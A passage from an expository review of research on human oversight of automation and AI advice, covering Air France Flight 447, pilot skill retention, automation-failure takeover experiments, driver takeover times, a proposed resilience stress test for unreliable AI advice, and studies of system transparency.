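It was equally critical of the training. The copilots had never practised flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. Their stall exercises had taken place at low altitude, and they had expected the warning and prepared their response. Air France's manual had 38 pages on the physics of high-altitude flight, but the pilots apparently had not absorbed it well enough to use it, which fits Bainbridge's warning about classroom teaching.

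Automation had removed the opportunity to fly by hand at high altitude, so the copilots may never have learned the skill. Flight 447 is therefore weaker evidence of deskilling than it may seem.

Other crews had struggled to understand the same fault. The BEA studied thirteen earlier cases of unreliable airspeed on A330s and the similar A340, and found no sign that any crew had applied the procedure. Four crews did not identify the problem correctly. Stall warnings sounded in nine cases, and many pilots in such events thought the warning made no sense. All thirteen aircraft still stayed within their safe limits. Their pilots mostly kept the nose where it was or descended until the airspeed readings returned, so they retained control without fully understanding the fault.

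Because of these good outcomes, the airline, the manufacturer and the authorities did not notice that crews weren't using the procedure. All three had treated its existence as protection against the risk. They had also assumed that a crew would steady the aircraft before diagnosing the fault. On Flight 447 the pilots failed to steady the aircraft, which made the fault much harder to diagnose.

### A test of sixteen airline pilots

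A single accident cannot show how common such difficulties are among pilots. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested sixteen working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged 17,844 hours of flying. All had trained extensively in flying by hand, but only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and flight director off.

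The researchers asked pilots to fly an arrival, an approach and an abandoned landing with different amounts of automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but offered no advice. During hand-flown arrivals, the pilots strayed off course in only 1 of 96 assignments. They missed the assigned speed in 18 of 96, compared with 4 of 48 on autopilot, but automation had no statistically significant effect on performance in this phase. Speed control was worse during abandoned landings, where pilots missed 12 of 32 assignments in one of the hand-flown conditions.

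The pilots had more serious trouble navigating without the flight computer. Fifteen of the sixteen could still tune a radio beacon and fly to it. But seven misjudged the point at which they had to abandon the landing, six did not fly the published heading afterwards, and three descended below the minimum altitude. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a significant error. Casner described the mental work to Inside Science: "You have to build that picture, rely on it, and update it."

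The researchers also introduced three instrument faults after secretly disabling the system that would have announced them. The table shows how many of the sixteen pilots did each thing.

| Fault | Remarked on a problem | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Let it affect the flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altimeter lagging | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 left the assigned altitude |
| Heading indicator wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 left the assigned heading |
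| All airspeeds wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

The airspeed test most closely resembles Flight 447. Almost all the pilots diagnosed the fault, but almost all also flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, so a correct diagnosis did not guarantee safe flying. Fourteen of the sixteen correctly lowered the nose at the first warning. Half resolved the problem after no more than two warnings, while the others set off between four and thirteen.

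Casner and colleagues concluded that hand-flying skills survive long use of automation better than the thinking skills needed for manual flight. Their results fit that conclusion, as does earlier research on pilots who stopped flying for several months. However, they did not test the pilots in their own study before those pilots got used to automation, or compare them with pilots who had flown without it, so the pilots may have done worse on the thinking tasks because those tasks were harder.

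They also asked the pilots every couple of minutes whether they were thinking about the flight. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and set off more stall warnings in the airspeed test (0.76). Following the automation closely may help pilots maintain their skills, but weaker pilots may also be more prone to mind wandering. Laboratory takeover studies are better at separating such explanations because the researchers decide who gets which automation.

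### Training since the accident

Air France replaced the most vulnerable type of probe within days of the crash. That summer it gave its Airbus pilots an extra simulator session covering unreliable airspeed in cruise, high-altitude flight in alternate law and the approach to a stall. The BEA later recommended regular practice in flying by hand near a stall, including at high altitude. It also wanted training to include surprises, because pilots who know what is coming learn little about how they react when startled.

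Regulators slowly made much of this compulsory. A 2013 rule gave US airlines until March 2019 to train pilots to recover from stalls and from upsets, in which an aircraft unintentionally leaves its normal range of attitude or speed. Since December 2019, European rules have required people training as airline pilots to practise upset recovery in a real aeroplane. Both requirements were still in force in 2025. Practice in routine hand flying depends more on guidance, such as a non-binding 2022 circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration that encourages airlines to give pilots opportunities for it.

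It is hard to tell how well this training works, because such accidents are too rare for a few years without one to prove much, and because aircraft and probes have changed along with the training. Two more airliners, one flown for Air Algérie and one by Indonesia AirAsia, crashed after stalls in 2014, before the new requirements took full effect. France-Guyane's *Ouagadougou-Alger* (2026) reports that a Paris court convicted Swiftair, which owned the Air Algérie aircraft, of involuntary manslaughter in September 2026.

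Casner and colleagues found one reason to doubt older forms of training. Seven of their sixteen pilots said they at least sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in regular airline training, yet they did no better than the others on any of the three faults. A study this small could easily have missed a modest benefit, but the researchers suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures. The drills without AI that Lin and colleagues recommend could fail in the same way if they all used the same fault.

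### How far the comparison goes

Flight 447 had a conventional autopilot, which follows fixed rules. When its measurements became unreliable, it disconnected and sounded an alarm, which the nurse in the hospital example did not have. The pilots therefore knew within a second that something was wrong.

The pilots were licensed professionals with a written procedure, recent simulator training and instruments that kept working without the autopilot. Many people who use AI at work have none of these, so they may find it harder to regain their understanding of the task.

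People whose AI-assisted systems fail usually have more time than the pilots of Flight 447. The pilots had 46 seconds between the autopilot disconnection and the long stall warning, and the BEA doubted that they could still have recovered after about two minutes. A programmer can often take a faulty feature offline and spend an afternoon reading the code. Because pilots may have so little time, they memorise the first actions so that they can steady the aircraft before they understand the fault. When a person has hours or days, it matters more whether they can find the evidence and still know how to reason from it.

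## Experiments in which automation stops and people take over

An experiment can separate the effect of automation from the other things that go wrong in an accident. In the standard design, researchers train people on a task, give some of them an automated aid, and then make the aid fail without warning. They measure *return-to-manual performance*, how well people do the task just after taking over, and compare it with the performance of people who never had the aid. If researchers assign the aid at random, a difference between the groups probably comes from having worked with it.

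Researchers often leave out the unaided group and compare people who had more automation with people who had less. They can then tell which kind of aid leaves people better prepared for a failure, but not whether people would have been better off with no aid.

The *degree of automation* is how much of a task the machine does. A machine can gather information, analyse it, choose an action and carry it out. The degree of automation rises as the machine does more of these things or does them more completely. The ranking software on the hospital ward gathers and analyses information. Its degree of automation would be higher if it also chose a bed and paged the doctor to go there.

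### A simulated space capsule

In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) asked 56 engineering students to look after the life-support system of a simulated space capsule. The system ran by itself until something broke, such as a valve or a sensor. The student then had to find the cause, order the right repair and control the affected part by hand for the minute the repair took. Each instrument reading stayed hidden until the student clicked on it, so the researchers knew which readings each student had checked.

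After a training session of four and a half hours, the researchers divided the students at random into four groups of 14:

- One group had no aid.
- One had an aid that diagnosed each fault.
- One had an aid that also listed the actions to take.
- One had an aid that carried out those actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis and the plan.

Everyone worked by hand for 40 minutes. The three aided groups then used their aids for two hours, and finally everyone worked by hand for another 40 minutes.

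While the aids worked, students who had one got almost every diagnosis right, compared with 91 percent for students without one. Students whose aid also carried out the actions took 21 seconds to settle on a diagnosis, compared with 28 seconds for the other aided groups. All three aids offered the same diagnoses, so the faster students apparently checked them less before accepting them.

Losing the aid did little harm. The aided students diagnosed faults as accurately in the final block as in the first, and faster. The only harm appeared in controlling the oxygen level by hand. The two groups that had carried out the actions themselves got much better at this between the first block and the last, whereas the group whose aid had acted for them got slightly worse. The difference was statistically significant, but Manzey and colleagues called the evidence weak. Two hours is a short time in which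 to forget a skill, so these students had probably just missed practice that the others got.

A wrong diagnosis from an aid hurt performance much more. Near the end of the two hours, each aid misdiagnosed one fault, and 18 of the 42 aided students accepted the wrong diagnosis, although the researchers had warned them to check the aid's answers. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The three aids did not differ significantly in how many students they misled.

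Eleven of the 18 students had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong. They spent no longer on each reading than they did when the aid was right, whereas students who caught the error slowed down. To find out why, the researchers ran a second experiment with 88 students, in which they stopped the simulation just after the decision and asked each student what they had seen. The results pointed to three separate causes: checking too little, looking at the readings without taking them in, and noticing the contradiction but following the aid anyway.

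The misled students had apparently not forgotten how to diagnose faults, since the aided groups diagnosed them well in the next block. Many students who had just failed to catch a wrong diagnosis would probably have passed a drill with the aid switched off, of the kind Lin and colleagues recommend. To find out whether staff catch errors, employers would have to test them with the aid running and giving wrong answers.

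### Where the cost becomes marked

Manzey and Onnasch also worked with colleagues on a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, including the space capsule experiment, that compared different degrees of automation. For each experiment, they ranked the degrees of automation from low to high and the results from worse to better, then calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and −1 means the rankings run in opposite directions.

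More automation was associated with better routine performance (0.51), but with worse performance after a return to manual control (−0.34) and worse situation awareness (−0.29). This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the harder they fall (Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, *Absence of DOA Effect but No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, 2020).

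People seemed to perform markedly worse after automation stopped if it had gone beyond analysing information and begun to choose actions. In the six experiments that compared these two kinds of automation, the value for return-to-manual performance was −0.90. The proposed explanation is the generation effect, in which people who have chosen the actions themselves know more about the situation when the automation stops.

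This is plausible, but the figure of −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the six experiments measured return-to-manual performance, and the same three researchers, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, carried out both. One of these, the space capsule experiment, contributed a value of −0.82, although the researchers called the effect weak in their report. The value was large because the ranking method records whether a difference is statistically significant but ignores its size.

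### Do professionals show the same effect?

Most of the people in these experiments were students doing tasks they had just learned. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), pointed out that only four of the 18 experiments used anyone else, and that those four gave little support to the predicted pattern. They also doubted that the ranking method could support conclusions about performance, workload or situation awareness. However, only one of the four, a test of air traffic controllers, measured what happened when people had to resume the task themselves. It found no effect of the degree of automation, but a single experiment is weak evidence against the pattern too.

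The two critics, Jamieson and Skraaning, then analysed an experiment of their own in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020). Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, using a computerised system that could take over varying amounts of the work. With more automation, the crews' situation awareness improved, and neither their workload nor their handling of failures changed measurably.

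Wickens and colleagues replied that the failure was in the plant, not in the automation. A valve did not close, but the system that helped the crew with its procedures kept working. More help from a working system could well make a broken valve easier to deal with, but the lumberjack effect concerns what happens when the help is wrong or missing. This objection seems decisive for return-to-manual performance.

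Their other objections weaken the experiment but do not overturn it. The test of situation awareness covered which measurements mattered, but should also have covered their current values. With eight crews in each condition, the experiment might have missed a real effect, and it included no measure of routine performance. The operators' own ratings did suggest they felt further out of the loop with more automation. In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each point and kept their conclusion.

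Some evidence from professionals supports the lumberjack effect. Manzey and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which airline pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. One aid told them where the ice was, and another also recommended what to do. Both aids improved the pilots' decisions when they were accurate, but when they were wrong, the pilots did worse than with no aid, and the aid that recommended actions did more harm. However, the experiment tested the effect of bad advice, which is a different problem from losing an aid.

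By 2024, researchers were debating what should count as an automation failure, and Jamieson and Skraaning used aviation accidents to argue that experiments had defined it too narrowly. On Flight 447, for example, the autopilot disconnected as designed, and several other automatic functions then confused the pilots. Researchers have not yet established whether automation harms experienced professionals as much as it harms students.

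### Predicting a poor takeover

If a supervisor's condition before a failure predicted how well they would cope, an employer could step in early, for example by giving a tired person less to do. Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025) tested whether it does in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*. In a simulation of air traffic control, 204 students had to stop aircraft from coming too close to each other. For half of them, the automation highlighted pairs at the same altitude on converging paths, and the student decided whether to act. For the other half, the automation moved one of the two aircraft to a new altitude by itself.

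In both groups the automation missed 6 of 30 conflicts, and nothing on the screen showed that it had failed. Students with the higher degree of automation took 12.1 seconds longer on average than the other group to resolve the missed conflicts, but they resolved about as many and raised fewer false alarms. No group worked without automation throughout, so the experiment cannot show how either degree of automation affected performance compared with none.

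Every three minutes the simulation paused while the students rated their workload, fatigue, trust in the automation and engagement from 1 to 10. The ratings before a failure predicted whether a student would catch the conflict. When workload was one point above a student's own average, the odds of catching it were lower by a factor of 1.75, and for fatigue the factor was 1.40. Higher trust was associated with better odds, by a factor of 1.36, possibly because students trusted the automation more once they had learned what it tended to miss.

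These results differ from those of the same team's earlier experiment. In *Return-to-Manual Performance can be Predicted Before Automation Fails* (2024), rising trust slowed the responses of people whose trust was already average or high, and workload had no effect. More fatigue made people faster if they were less tired than most. When Griffiths and colleagues used the same higher degree of automation again, they could not reproduce the results for trust or fatigue. The students in the later experiment were more tired and reported a higher workload than those in the earlier one, which may explain part of the difference.

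Taking someone off a task because of a trust rating would therefore be premature. The case for watching workload and fatigue is somewhat better, because both can make people perform worse in other kinds of work too. But that case still rests on students' own ratings during a task they had learned the same day.

### Time to act and time to understand

Research on cars provides some of the best figures for how long a takeover lasts. A conditionally automated car drives itself in suitable conditions, while the driver may read or watch a film, and asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on these handovers and defines takeover time as the interval between the request and the driver's first deliberate steering or braking. One meta-analysis in the review found an average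 of 2.72 seconds, with averages in individual studies ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Some drivers take much longer than average, so a warning timed for the average driver may come too late for them to take over safely.

A driver who has turned the wheel may still not know what is around the car. *Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) cites evidence that drivers who already have control still need more time to perceive everything that matters. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* (2026) notes that fast responses can come with abrupt braking and smaller safety margins. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) reports that drivers with more situation awareness looked up sooner, but situation awareness added little to explaining their takeover time.

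The extra time people need depends on what they have to understand. The table shows the average takeover time from Liang and colleagues' review alongside findings collected in *Updating our understanding of situation awareness in relation to remote operators* (2021).

| What the person does | Time needed |
|---|---|
| Steers or brakes deliberately for the first time | 2.72 seconds on average |
| Becomes aware of hazards that are about to develop | About 8 seconds |
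| Feels safe enough to take over | About 12 seconds |
| Reproduces the positions of the surrounding cars | 7 to 20 seconds |
| Judges the speed of other cars relative to their own | 20 seconds or more |

These figures come from different experiments, so they are not successive stages of one takeover. For the last two, people watched videos of traffic without driving. Still, the figures suggest that people can act several times sooner than they can understand the scene.

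The best length of warning depends on what designers want from it. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) cites one experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with 3 seconds' warning but most safely with 7, and another in which situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds. Designers who considered only reaction time would choose the shortest warning, which leaves drivers little time to understand the road. Researchers have often used 7 seconds for distracted drivers, although an early experiment found that drivers' situation awareness was low with that much time. But drivers may mistake very long warnings for false alarms.

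All these warnings depend on the car detecting that it needs help. *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) calls failure without warning the worst case because drivers may not realise that they have to act, and adds that keeping their eyes on the road is not enough to ensure a timely response. The nurse with the faulty list faces the same kind of failure.

She would also need far more than 20 seconds to understand the ward. A driver can see most of the relevant facts through the windscreen, but the information she needs is spread over forty beds and their charts. Bainbridge's plant operators allowed themselves 15 to 30 minutes before a shift, which is probably a better guide to this kind of work than any figure from driving.

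### Sudden threshold or gradual decline

Lin and colleagues claim that oversight collapses below a certain level of understanding. To show this, researchers would have to measure how much people understood just before a failure and find a level below which success dropped steeply. None of these experiments did that. Griffiths and colleagues did not measure situation awareness, and the meta-analysis used rankings, which can show that performance gets worse but not whether the decline is gradual or steep.

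The larger drawbacks that appear when machines begin to choose actions reflect a change in the work people do. They don't measure how much understanding people had left, so they aren't evidence of such a threshold. The meta-analysis also found no degree of automation below which the benefits came without drawbacks, which fits a gradual decline better than a safe range with a sharp limit.

Results from air traffic control also cast doubt on a fixed pass mark for each person. About 63 percent of the variation in whether students caught a missed conflict, and 85 percent in how quickly they resolved it, occurred within the same student from one failure to the next. Some conflicts were presumably harder than others, but a supervisor who copes with one failure may still not cope with another half an hour later.

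A gradual decline can still have sudden consequences when there is a deadline. The students with more automation were 12.1 seconds slower. That delay makes no difference if a conflict is two minutes away, but if a student would otherwise have separated the aircraft with ten seconds to spare, the aircraft come too close. Whether oversight fails therefore depends as much on the time available as on what the person understands.

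## A stress test with unreliable AI advice

Automation often keeps running after it goes wrong, as the ranking software did on the hospital ward. The person using it then has to notice that the advice has become bad and still do the job well while more bad advice arrives. Liu (2026) proposed the Resilience Stress Test in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* to measure how much of their performance people maintain under these conditions.

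Resilience has a narrower meaning here than in the meta-analysis of workplace programmes for coping with stress, which Liu also co-wrote. It describes how well someone performs one task when the advice gets worse in one particular way, so a person may be resilient when planning trips but not when playing chess.

### The formulas

The test starts with a measure of performance, *q*, such as the share of decisions a person gets right. Its value before the advice gets worse is the baseline, *q*₀. Dividing later performance by the baseline gives normalised performance:

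*p* = *q* / *q*₀

A person whose accuracy falls from 80 percent to 60 percent has a *p* of 0.75. Dividing by the baseline separates people who did badly all along from people whose accuracy dropped when the advice got worse.

Two numbers then summarise what happened:

- *Deepest loss*, *D*, is 1 minus the lowest value of *p*.
- *Retained function*, *FR*, is 1 minus the average shortfall. The shortfall in each period is 1 − *p*, or zero if the person did better than the baseline.

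Suppose two people both fall to half their baseline in one period, and only one returns to baseline in the next. Both have a *D* of 0.5, but the person who recovered has an *FR* of 0.75, while the other has an *FR* of 0.5.

### Thirty chess puzzles

*Data on human decision, feedback, and confidence* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment that gave Liu the strongest evidence. The researchers asked 100 people who knew the rules of chess to solve 30 puzzles. For each puzzle, the player chose a move, saw the AI's suggestion, made a final move and learned whether that move was advantageous. The AI suggested either the best move or the seventh best, which was always disadvantageous.

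For 50 of the players, the AI suggested the best move 80 percent of the time in the first 20 puzzles and 20 percent of the time in the last ten. The other 50 had the bad AI first and the good one afterwards. The table shows how players did when the AI got worse, with puzzles 11 to 20 as the baseline.

| Puzzles | Share of good final moves (*q*) | Divided by baseline (*p*) | Shortfall (1 − *p*) |
|---|---|---|---|
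| 11–20 | 0.696 | 1 | 0 |
| 21–25 | 0.208 | 0.299 | 0.701 |
| 26–30 | 0.328 | 0.471 | 0.529 |

The larger shortfall is the deepest loss, so *D* = 0.701. The two shortfalls average 0.615, so *FR* = 1 − 0.615 = 0.385. The players kept a little under two-fifths of their earlier performance over the last ten puzzles.

Liu also calculated scores for individual players, leaving out two whose baselines were too low to divide by safely. Only four of the remaining 48 (8.3 percent) got back to at least 90 percent of their own baseline in the last five puzzles.

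Liu checked whether the players did worse because they were tired or because the later puzzles were harder. Either should also have worsened their first moves, which they chose before seeing the AI's suggestion, but these did not worsen measurably compared with the other group's. The damage therefore happened between the first move and the final one, when players took the AI's suggestion into account. Liu calls this a placebo check because the AI could not have directly affected the first moves.

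The players recovered slowly even though they received feedback after every puzzle. The original analysis, *Human confidence in artificial intelligence and in themselves* (Chong, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), suggests why. Players' confidence in themselves, not in the AI, determined whether they accepted its suggestions. They often blamed themselves for bad results, so they kept relying on an AI that was performing poorly. The nurse on the ward would probably recover even more slowly, because nobody tells her after each decision whether it was right.

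### Losing help and being misled

People can have a low *FR* even when bad advice leaves them no worse off than no advice would. Two players might each find a good move 40 percent of the time on their own. One ignores the AI, scores 0.4 both before and after the advice turns bad, and has a perfect *FR* of 1. The other scores 0.8 with the good advice, notices at once when it turns bad, and goes back to her own moves and a score of 0.4. Her *FR* is only 0.5, although she used the AI better.

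Players had the AI's help during the chess baseline. Liu recommends a baseline that is either unaided or stable, and this one was probably neither. *FR* rises to 0.443 if the baseline includes all of the first 20 puzzles. That implies that players made good final moves about 51 percent of the time in the first ten puzzles and 70 percent in the next ten, so they were still improving.

An experiment in *Interacting with fallible AI* (Peters and Scharlau, 2025) shows how much the choice of baseline can matter. In it, 131 people sorted images into two types, first alone and then, in a later session, with advice that supposedly came from an AI. The researchers measured performance with *d*′, which describes how well someone can tell two categories apart and is zero for someone who is guessing. Average *d*′ was 0.95 when people worked alone and 2.0 with advice that was right about 90 percent of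 the time. When the researchers then reduced the accuracy of the advice in steps to 45 percent, *d*′ fell to about 1.3.

With unreliable advice, people performed about a third worse than in the assisted baseline but still better than they had alone, though practice may explain some of that improvement because everyone did the unaided session first. Wrong advice did mislead them, and *d*′ was only 0.28 on the images where they received it, but the correct advice on other images more than made up for this.

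### Before and after a single piece of advice

Often an AI is right most of the time and occasionally wrong, with no lasting change in its quality. For these cases Liu uses a simpler measure, calculated only from decisions where the AI was wrong. *B*⁻ is the share of those decisions that people got right before they saw the advice, and *CP*⁻ is the share they got right afterwards. The change is

*Δ*⁻ = *CP*⁻ − *B*⁻

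In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025) asked 223 dermatologists to judge whether skin lesions in 24 images were benign or malignant, before and after advice from an AI that was wrong about five of the images. Of the 1,115 decisions with wrong advice (223 × 5), the dermatologists got 569 right before the advice and 490 right after it, so *B*⁻ is 0.510, *CP*⁻ is 0.439 and *Δ*⁻ is −0.071.

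Liu applied the same calculation to two experiments. In one, people who did not necessarily have expertise matched pictures to periods of art, and in the other, people planned trips.

| Task | People | Right before wrong advice (*B*⁻) | Right after it (*CP*⁻) | Change (*Δ*⁻) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Art | 244 | 0.512 | 0.340 | −0.172 |
| Dermatology | 223 | 0.510 | 0.439 | −0.071 |
| Trip planning | 258 | 0.473 | 0.457 | −0.016 |

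The people judging art lost about a third of their correct answers, and the dermatologists lost about a seventh. The tasks differed as well as the people, so expertise may not explain the dermatologists' smaller loss.

The dermatologists also ignored most of the good advice, switching to the correct answer only 10 percent of the time when they were wrong at first and the AI was right. Correct advice led to 133 more right answers and wrong advice led to 79 fewer, a net gain of 54 out of 5,352 decisions.

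The trade-off between resisting bad advice and benefiting from good advice was clearer in the art data. People who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right, with a rank correlation of −0.419. The pattern was stronger, at −0.613, for those whose accuracy fell least after wrong advice. The corresponding correlations in dermatology were weaker.

Someone who rejects every suggestion will have a *Δ*⁻ of zero, which looks like perfect resilience. Liu therefore recommends always reporting how people perform when the advice is correct as well. Otherwise a designer could score well by making an AI so frustrating that people don't use it.

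Telling people to be sceptical does not avoid the trade-off. Peters and Scharlau told some participants to remain cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI. These participants gained less from correct advice than the others, and the instruction gave them little or no protection from wrong advice.

### Trips that were hard to begin with

The trip-planning data show why it helps to record people's first answers. In *Dealing with Uncertainty*, Salimzadeh, He and Gadiraju (2024) varied how much information people had to handle and how unpredictable the outcome was. They found that people relied on the AI more, and less appropriately, when the task was complex and uncertain.

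Across the six versions of the task, the share of right final answers after wrong advice ranged from 0.209 to 0.721 and differed clearly with complexity. But people's first answers had varied in nearly the same way, and after Liu adjusted for those, the effect of complexity was no longer statistically significant (*p* = 0.119, where *p* is the p-value, not normalised performance). The results therefore don't show that people are much easier to mislead on complex tasks.

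Most of the errors that remained after the bad advice therefore predated it. An experiment of this size could still have missed a moderate effect of complexity. The result also does not contradict Salimzadeh and colleagues, who measured how people used the advice in general, whereas Liu measured only how accurate people were when the advice was wrong.

### Knowing how well you are doing

People who judge their own ability more accurately might know better when to overrule an AI. *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) tested a tutorial meant to improve this judgment. In the study, 249 people answered two sets of six logic questions, with advice from an AI that was right on four in each set. Between the sets, about half of them took the tutorial, which consisted of four practice questions with the correct answers and explanations of any mistakes. After each set, everyone estimated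 how many questions they had got right.

Among the 87 people who took the tutorial and had misjudged their first score, the average error in judging it fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14. Their overall performance did not improve significantly. Liu then compared people who had and had not taken the tutorial, using only questions where the AI was wrong. The tutorial changed the share of correct final answers by an estimated −1.4 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval −8.9 to 6.0), so a large benefit is unlikely.

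The average combines changes in opposite directions. People who had overestimated themselves improved from 46 percent right to 51 percent, which was not statistically significant. People who had underestimated themselves fell from 73 percent to 55 percent. He and colleagues suggest that the tutorial may have made the second group feel superior to the AI.

Chance may be a simpler explanation for much of this. People who score higher than they expected have often been lucky, so they are likely to do worse next time with or without a tutorial. Chance may also explain the improvement in self-assessment. The comparison left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right, and people selected because their first estimates were wrong will usually estimate more accurately the second time.

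Students' awareness of how much they rely on AI may still matter. In *College students' metacognitive awareness of generative-AI reliance* (2026), students who judged their reliance on ChatGPT more accurately accepted less of its wrong advice (correlation −0.44). But the researchers measured both during the same task and do not claim that one caused the other.

### Good performance without understanding

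Liu's test measures performance, which can return without understanding. In the last part of Peters and Scharlau's experiment, the advice became about 90 percent accurate again, and *d*′ returned to 2.0. By Liu's formulas, that would be a complete recovery. But scores rose because the AI had improved, and they were no higher than before the bad period, so people had apparently not become better at spotting errors.

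The AI was also present throughout all five of Liu's datasets, unlike in experiments where automation stops and people take over. The datasets therefore cannot show whether harm remains after the AI is removed. *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023) found that people who had classified images with help from a biased AI still made more errors after it was removed than people who had never had its help.

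In a later experiment, reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (2026), people classified samples of dark and light cells, and the AI was wrong about one kind of sample. After the AI was gone, people who had used it without a warning misclassified 24 percent of those samples, compared with 15 percent for people warned that it could make errors and 6 percent for people who had never used it. So a warning can reduce this lasting harm, even though advice to be sceptical did little for Peters and Scharlau's participants while the AI was still there.

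Ten chess puzzles are also too few to show how far people would eventually recover. Players improved from 0.208 on the first five to 0.328 on the last five, and they might have kept improving or stopped there. The two sets contained different puzzles, so some of the improvement could have come from easier positions.

Liu chose the formulas after examining datasets that other researchers had collected for other purposes. That is a reasonable way to develop a measure, but testing it properly would require fixing the formulas before collecting new data and giving each person more cases. In the art and dermatology experiments, each person saw only five wrong suggestions, so one answer changes their score by 20 percentage points. Such a score is too imprecise for an employer to use in deciding who is fit to supervise an AI.

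The test comes closest to measuring verification, one of the three capacities that Lin and colleagues require, because people who catch wrong advice score better. It does not measure whether they could rebuild the reasoning, and it can even penalise boundary awareness. The dermatologists answered on a scale from 0 (definitely benign) to 100 (definitely malignant), and Küper and colleagues counted answers near the middle as wrong. A dermatologist who moved from a confident correct answer to "I'm not sure" after seeing a wrong recommendation therefore counted as misled. In a clinic, that doubt might have led to a useful second opinion.

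AI advice can make people much less willing to admit doubt. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes an experiment in which people said "I don't know" 44 percent of the time without AI and 3 percent of the time with it. Their accuracy fell from 27 to 9 percent, while their confidence rose from 30 to 76 percent. Measuring only accuracy would have missed the loss of caution.

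### Adding a test of reconstruction

The chess experiment would be fairly easy to extend. The puzzles are four-move checkmates, but players had to find only one move, which they could copy from the AI or guess. After the AI started giving bad advice, the researchers could remove it and ask players to play out the whole sequence against the best replies. They could then move one piece and ask whether the plan still works, a question that someone who had only memorised the moves would probably fail.

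Some of the positions should have no forced checkmate, and players should be able to answer that there is none. That would test whether they recognise when a problem has no solution of the kind they expect. Researchers could also ask players whether and when the AI's advice had changed.

Liu's formulas would still work, because *q* can be any outcome worth protecting, such as the share of sequences a player completes correctly within five minutes. The baseline would come from puzzles the same player solved without AI at the start. A second group would never use AI, to show how much people improve or tire without it. Repeating the test with longer time limits would distinguish people who have lost the ability from people who need ten minutes to get it back.

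Asking players to explain their moves would be less reliable, because strong players may find the right move without being able to say how, and weak players may explain bad moves fluently.

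## Experiments on transparency: what showing the system's reasoning does

The nurse with the faulty list could see the order of her patients but not the reasons for it. If the screen had also shown that the man in bed 14 moved down because of normal blood tests, and that the laboratory had sent no tests for him, she could have spotted the fault immediately. *Transparency* means showing the user what a system is doing, why, and how sure it is. The best argument for it is that it could make silent errors visible.

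Transparency might also avoid the trade-off in the takeover experiments, where more automation improved routine work but left people less prepared for its failure. A transparent system could do just as much of the work and still keep people informed. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022) call this possibility a "free lunch" in their review of the evidence, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*.

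One argument is that people fall out of the loop because automation gives them too little information, not necessarily because of automation itself. If so, better displays should solve most of the problem. The generation effect suggests they would not, because people would still be reading the reasoning instead of doing it. Researchers could test this by explaining a system's decisions to some people, then taking the system away and seeing what those people can do alone. Most transparency experiments instead test whether people use advice better while the explanation is in front of them, which is easier to test.

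### Three levels

Many of these experiments follow a model that Chen and colleagues published for the US Army Research Laboratory in 2014. It divides transparency into three levels:

- *Level 1* covers the system's goals, intentions and proposed actions.
- *Level 2* adds the reasoning behind them.
- *Level 3* adds what the system expects to happen if the user follows its advice, and how uncertain that is.

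On the ward, Level 1 would be the list, with a note that it ranks patients by their risk of becoming critically ill within a day. Level 2 would show the pulse, blood pressure and blood tests used to rank each patient. Level 3 might show an estimated risk of 4 percent for the man in bed 14, with a range from 1 to 15 percent.

All three levels could still have misled the nurse on the night of the fault. A Level 2 display that read "blood tests: normal" would have given her a reason to believe the wrong ranking. She needed one that read "no result received, normal value assumed". The model describes the kinds of information to show, but designers still have to work out which facts would expose an error.

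Researchers also apply the levels differently. *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023) uses a scheme in which the most transparent systems show their confidence, while *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) treats confidence separately. Two "highly transparent" systems may therefore have little in common, which may be one reason results vary.

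### What the reviews found

The most favourable summary is a 2023 meta-analysis by Sargent, Walters and Wickens, which covered both normal operation and automation failures. According to *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025), it found that transparency greatly improved accuracy, moderately improved speed and also improved situation awareness. However, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg later describe the accuracy gain as small to medium.

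Van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed 17 experiments, about half of them military. When people responded to a system's proposals or supervised it, transparency generally improved situation awareness and performance without adding to mental workload, although the results varied between tasks. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies, but the results were not enough to conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

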